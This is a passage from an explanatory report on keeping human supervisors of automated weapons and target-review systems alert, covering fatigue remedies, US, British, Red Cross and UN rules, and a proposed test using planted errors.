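Switching between manual and automatic control takes effort. In Rowan's experiment, a tracking task switched between the two during a 20-minute session. People's pupils were wider in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it, but not when he compared full minutes. Performance did not measurably change. The extra effort could have lasted much less than 30 seconds, since a strong response in the first few seconds would raise the average for the whole period. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to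 decide, so even a short adjustment matters in air defence. An adaptive system should probably not reassign tasks between the operator and the machine once an attack has begun.

### Selecting people

Personality tests have not identified operators who resist boredom, so they do not yet offer an alternative to alerts and sensors. In the MIT alert study, no trait was strongly related to performance. Conscientious students did slightly better in the session without alerts, but the link did not reach statistical significance. Regular gaming does not seem to protect people either. In a study by Alzahrani and colleagues, 34 trainee military pilots did a tiring mental task, and gamers and non-gamers slowed down by similar amounts on a reaction-time test.

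A trial shift may test applicants better than a questionnaire. Hart's volunteers differed greatly over four quiet hours, and a unit could watch how applicants handle a similar session. It would still need to find out whether people who do well in one session continue to do well over many shifts.

### Ranking the remedies

Breaks come before caffeine in this section because they may be more useful to a supervisor. The experiments on breaks used monitoring tasks, and rest can help with monotony as well as fatigue. Caffeine has better trials, but they tested sleepy people.

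| Remedy, strongest evidence first | Problem it treats | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Monotony and fatigue from the task | Simple laboratory displays |
| Caffeine | Sleep loss | No trials in drone or missile crews |
| Naps | Sleep loss | Small groups of airline pilots |
| Automation that takes over work | Overload | Short simulator sessions |
| Modafinil | Sleep loss | Little or no gain in simulated flying after 27 hours awake |
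| Planted targets | Reluctance to report rare events | Mostly baggage searches |
| Feedback and automation that hands work back | Monotony | Small trials, with mixed results or no measure of performance |
| Alerts at fixed times | Monotony | One trial of nine people, with no benefit |
| Selection by personality | Monotony | Tests seldom predict performance |

The order would change for particular crews. A squadron with too few people can't give everyone breaks, but it can provide coffee and somewhere to nap. Reviewers who approve nearly everything need planted errors more than rest. For an air-defence crew facing a large raid, help that takes over routine work may matter most, if it starts before the missiles arrive.

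## What military rules ask of the supervisor

Breaks, naps and planted errors all take staff time, so a unit that is short of people will probably adopt them only if a rule requires them. The main rules on autonomous weapons do not require these measures. They require that a person be able to judge or intervene, but they do not limit the length of a watch, set a minimum time for decisions or call for tests with tired operators. Separate limits on flying hours do address tiredness, but the American limits would let a drone pilot spend 15 eight-hour night shifts a month watching a screen on which little happens.

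### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers armed drones, missile defences and other weapons with automated functions. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, writes in *Noteworthy* that this is its first major update. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate".

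US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon may still have a supervisor, who must be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Under this arrangement, known as management by exception, the weapon keeps attacking unless the supervisor intervenes, so a slow response can allow great harm. An automatic battery that fired once a minute could launch about five missiles in the time the Gettysburg's crew took to order a cease-fire.

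Some of the directive's requirements would help a supervisor. The display must show the system's status and make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that, in a demonstration, its controls and training let people exercise judgement. A display that accurately showed the system's status might have helped the Gettysburg's new shift, which did not know that the identification system was faulty.

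The directive never mentions workload, fatigue or the length of a watch. It does list human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to make failures less likely. A careful service could take this to include errors by exhausted operators. It could also interpret the demand for "realistic" testing as a demand to test a crew at the end of a night shift, but a test with a rested crew would probably comply too. Other Pentagon standards call for an analysis of operator workload during design. Such an analysis can predict that a job will be too busy, but it is a poor substitute for observing a tired crew doing the job.

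Senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised weapons from this review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target objects, not people. These weapons still have to pass tests, and their operators still need training. The exemption makes military sense because nobody could shoot down a large salvo by hand, but it removes the extra review for the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to catch a mistake.

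It is less clear how far the directive protects people who review targets. It applies only to weapons, including those that point out or rank targets for an operator, so a program in a distant headquarters that only produces a list might fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, people who review its targets would come under the same rules on training and displays as a missile crew. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also treats the lack of an agreed definition as a serious gap.

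### Changes in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

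The memorandum does not mention fatigue either. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a clear display and a working off switch could meet that definition even if its operator had fallen asleep.

In April 2026, the Pentagon also revised its guidance on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the chapter, the Pentagon also expects AI to increase the pace of operations. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true of current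 systems, but if the chapter is right about later ones, more operators would have the kind of monitoring job that Mackworth's participants did badly, and less time to correct a mistake.

The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with a wider plan for responsible AI, which the Pentagon has not finished carrying out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten posts.

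The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, nobody is likely to notice if a system's reviewers start to approve everything.

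### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy does not always require someone to watch an autonomous weapon as it operates. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. The ministry argued that constant supervision can be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship has to shoot down a missile faster than a person can react. The policy sets no standard for how alert a supervisor must be.

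Setting limits in advance avoids some of the problems of a long watch, because a planner can set them when rested and a colleague can check them. However, the planner cannot foresee everything that will enter the area. A limit such as "fire at fast objects approaching the ship" would have covered the two jets returning to the Truman.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, it called for requirements that ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". Of all these texts, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of attention, because a supervisor who has stopped looking cannot supervise effectively. But the Red Cross did not say how many seconds count as timely or how to measure effectiveness.

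Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

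The conference outcome therefore places no new duty on a supervisor. The experts had agreed beforehand on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A report the group adopted by consensus in 2023 indicates what its members can accept. In it, the group told states to limit a weapon's targets and where, for how long and on what scale it operates, and to give operators appropriate training and instructions.

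Those limits on time and area may do more to reduce the harm from inattention than the training would. If a weapon can operate for only 30 minutes over an empty stretch of sea, it can do only limited harm even if its supervisor falls asleep. The 2023 report contains no figure for the length of a watch or the time a person needs to decide, but the experts could still add one to the new instrument.

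### Limits on flying hours

Armed forces deal with tiredness mainly through separate rules on flying and rest. The US Air Force has long limited its pilots to 56 flying hours in seven days, 125 in 30 days and 330 in 90 days. It also limits the length of a duty day and gives crews 12 hours off beforehand, with the chance to sleep for at least eight. Commanders can waive some of these limits when a mission seems to need it. The tired Predator pilots at Nellis had flown only about two-fifths of the hours allowed in 30 days.

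Limits on total hours take little account of the body clock. Suppose one pilot works from eight in the morning until four in the afternoon, and another from midnight until eight in the morning. Both then get the eight-hour chance to sleep that the rule requires, but the second pilot has to sleep in daylight, when the body is preparing to be awake, and may manage only five hours.

American airline rules vary the limit on duty hours by time of day. A two-pilot crew making one or two flights may be on duty for up to 14 hours if it starts at 8 a.m., but only nine if it starts at 1 a.m. The rules also generally allow no more than three consecutive night duties, unless the crew gets a rest break during each one. An air force could adopt similar limits for drone crews, but if it had too few people, it would have to fly fewer missions or break the rules.

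Limits on total hours can do little about monotony, because an hour circling an empty house counts the same as an hour following a car through traffic. In the simulator experiments, attention often declined within the first hour, so cutting a shift from ten hours to eight would leave most of the quiet watching in place. Half-hour watches would fit Mackworth's results better, but an eight-hour shift would then have 15 handovers. A unit could instead set a separate limit on unbroken watching, shorter for quiet missions than for busy ones.

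A good rule does not guarantee that crews get enough sleep. After the destroyer collisions of 2017, the US Navy told its surface ships to plan watches around a 24-hour day and give sailors at least seven hours' sleep. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that only 14 percent of officers on these ships got that much, while 67 percent got five hours or less. It also found that the ships were short of crew, which makes any schedule harder to keep.

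### Whether a supervisor is a safeguard

The Red Cross and many campaigners consider human control necessary to protect civilians. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex judgments. A person may notice that a soldier is surrendering or that a convoy contains children. If an attack is unlawful, a court also needs someone to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the American directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a policy, but considers the directive an inadequate response to these concerns.

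Other critics think many supervisors have control in name only. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined automated air-defence systems and concluded that decades of their use had already left operators with only a minimal role. Operators often lacked the time or information to question the system's output. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. The captain of the Gettysburg might say this describes him, although investigators thought he had enough information to decide correctly.

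Those who want a human safeguard can reply that poor supervision is a reason to give supervisors more time and better information. Even a reviewer who catches only 40 percent of the software's errors prevents some wrong strikes.

This reply holds only if the software would have been no better without a reviewer. Suppose the designers accepted ten errors in 1,000 because they expected this reviewer to catch 90 percent. They planned for one wrong strike but got six. If they couldn't have counted on a reviewer, they might have insisted on software that made one error in 1,000. Ben Green made a related objection in 2022, after studying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies can make flawed software seem acceptable.

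In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers, he says, are subject to fear, anger, exhaustion and biased judgement, so a machine might follow the law of war more reliably in some situations. The Vincennes case supports his argument, because the ship's computer correctly showed an airliner climbing while the crew reported a descent.

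Human error does not prove that a machine would do better, though. In the Tornado shootdown, the computer made the first mistake. A software fault can also simultaneously affect every battery that runs the software, whereas 50 different crews are unlikely to make an identical error on the same night. Tired or biased people may still choose an automated system's targets and write its rules, so human weaknesses remain. Heller's side can answer that engineers can fix a known fault in every battery at once but can't do the same for fatigue.

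Heller's argument is most convincing for narrow tasks with easily recognised targets, such as shooting down an anti-ship missile at sea far from any other aircraft. It is least convincing for telling a fighter from a civilian in a village, because people often disagree about the right answer even afterwards, so nobody can measure the machine's error rate. Supporters of a human safeguard have the same difficulty when they claim that a person would judge better. For most weapons, the answer depends on how many of the machine's mistakes a real crew catches, particularly late in a shift. Armed forces have not published that figure and may not know it.

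### A requirement that a unit could test

The American directive already requires a demonstration before a new autonomous weapon enters service, and monitoring afterwards for changes in how people use it. The Pentagon could define what the demonstration has to show. The number of problems a supervisor could acceptably miss would depend on how much harm each one does.

| What the rule would specify | Example |
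|---|---|
| Planted errors caught in the last hour of a shift | At least 80% |
| Good proposals wrongly rejected | No more than 5% |
| Longest unbroken watch | The longest at which crews still meet both standards |
| Time to decide | No less than crews needed in the test |
| Test conditions | Third night shift in a row, full workload, one source of information missing |

The limit on wrong rejections is necessary because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. It is important to test reviewers with a source of information missing because crews in combat often lose one, as the Patriot and Gettysburg crews did. The unit should also plant errors before the last hour, since people who expect a test only then may save their effort for it.

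A single shift would give too little evidence that a reviewer is above the standard. If the standard is catching 80 percent of errors, a reviewer who only just meets it has about a 4 percent chance of catching 14 in a row, so 14 out of 14 is fairly good evidence that a reviewer is above it. A reviewer who misses one would need to catch 21 out of 22 to give similar evidence. A 90 percent standard would require 29 out of 29. At four planted errors for every 100 real proposals, testing a reviewer on 29 errors takes 725 real proposals, which could take weeks to collect if only the last hour of each shift counts.

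Showing that performance falls during a shift takes far more data. To reliably detect a drop from 90 to 80 percent, a unit would need about 200 planted errors early in the shift and another 200 late. It could collect that many across many reviewers, but not from one. A minimum standard for the last hour is therefore more practical than a limit on how much performance may decline.

Planting test proposals works best for people who review targets. A missile crew would have to take the test in a simulator at the end of a real watch. A drone crew could take it on a training flight, during which someone would be told to walk out of the building the crew is watching. The crews would need to come from ordinary units and have had their usual amount of sleep.

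The rule would also have to cover what happens when crews fail the test. The unit could shorten the watch, add people or reduce the number of aircraft each person supervises, and then test again. If crews fail even on short watches, the commander should stop counting the supervisor as a safeguard. The weapon should then operate in that mode only if limits on its targets, area and operating time keep the risk acceptable with nobody watching.
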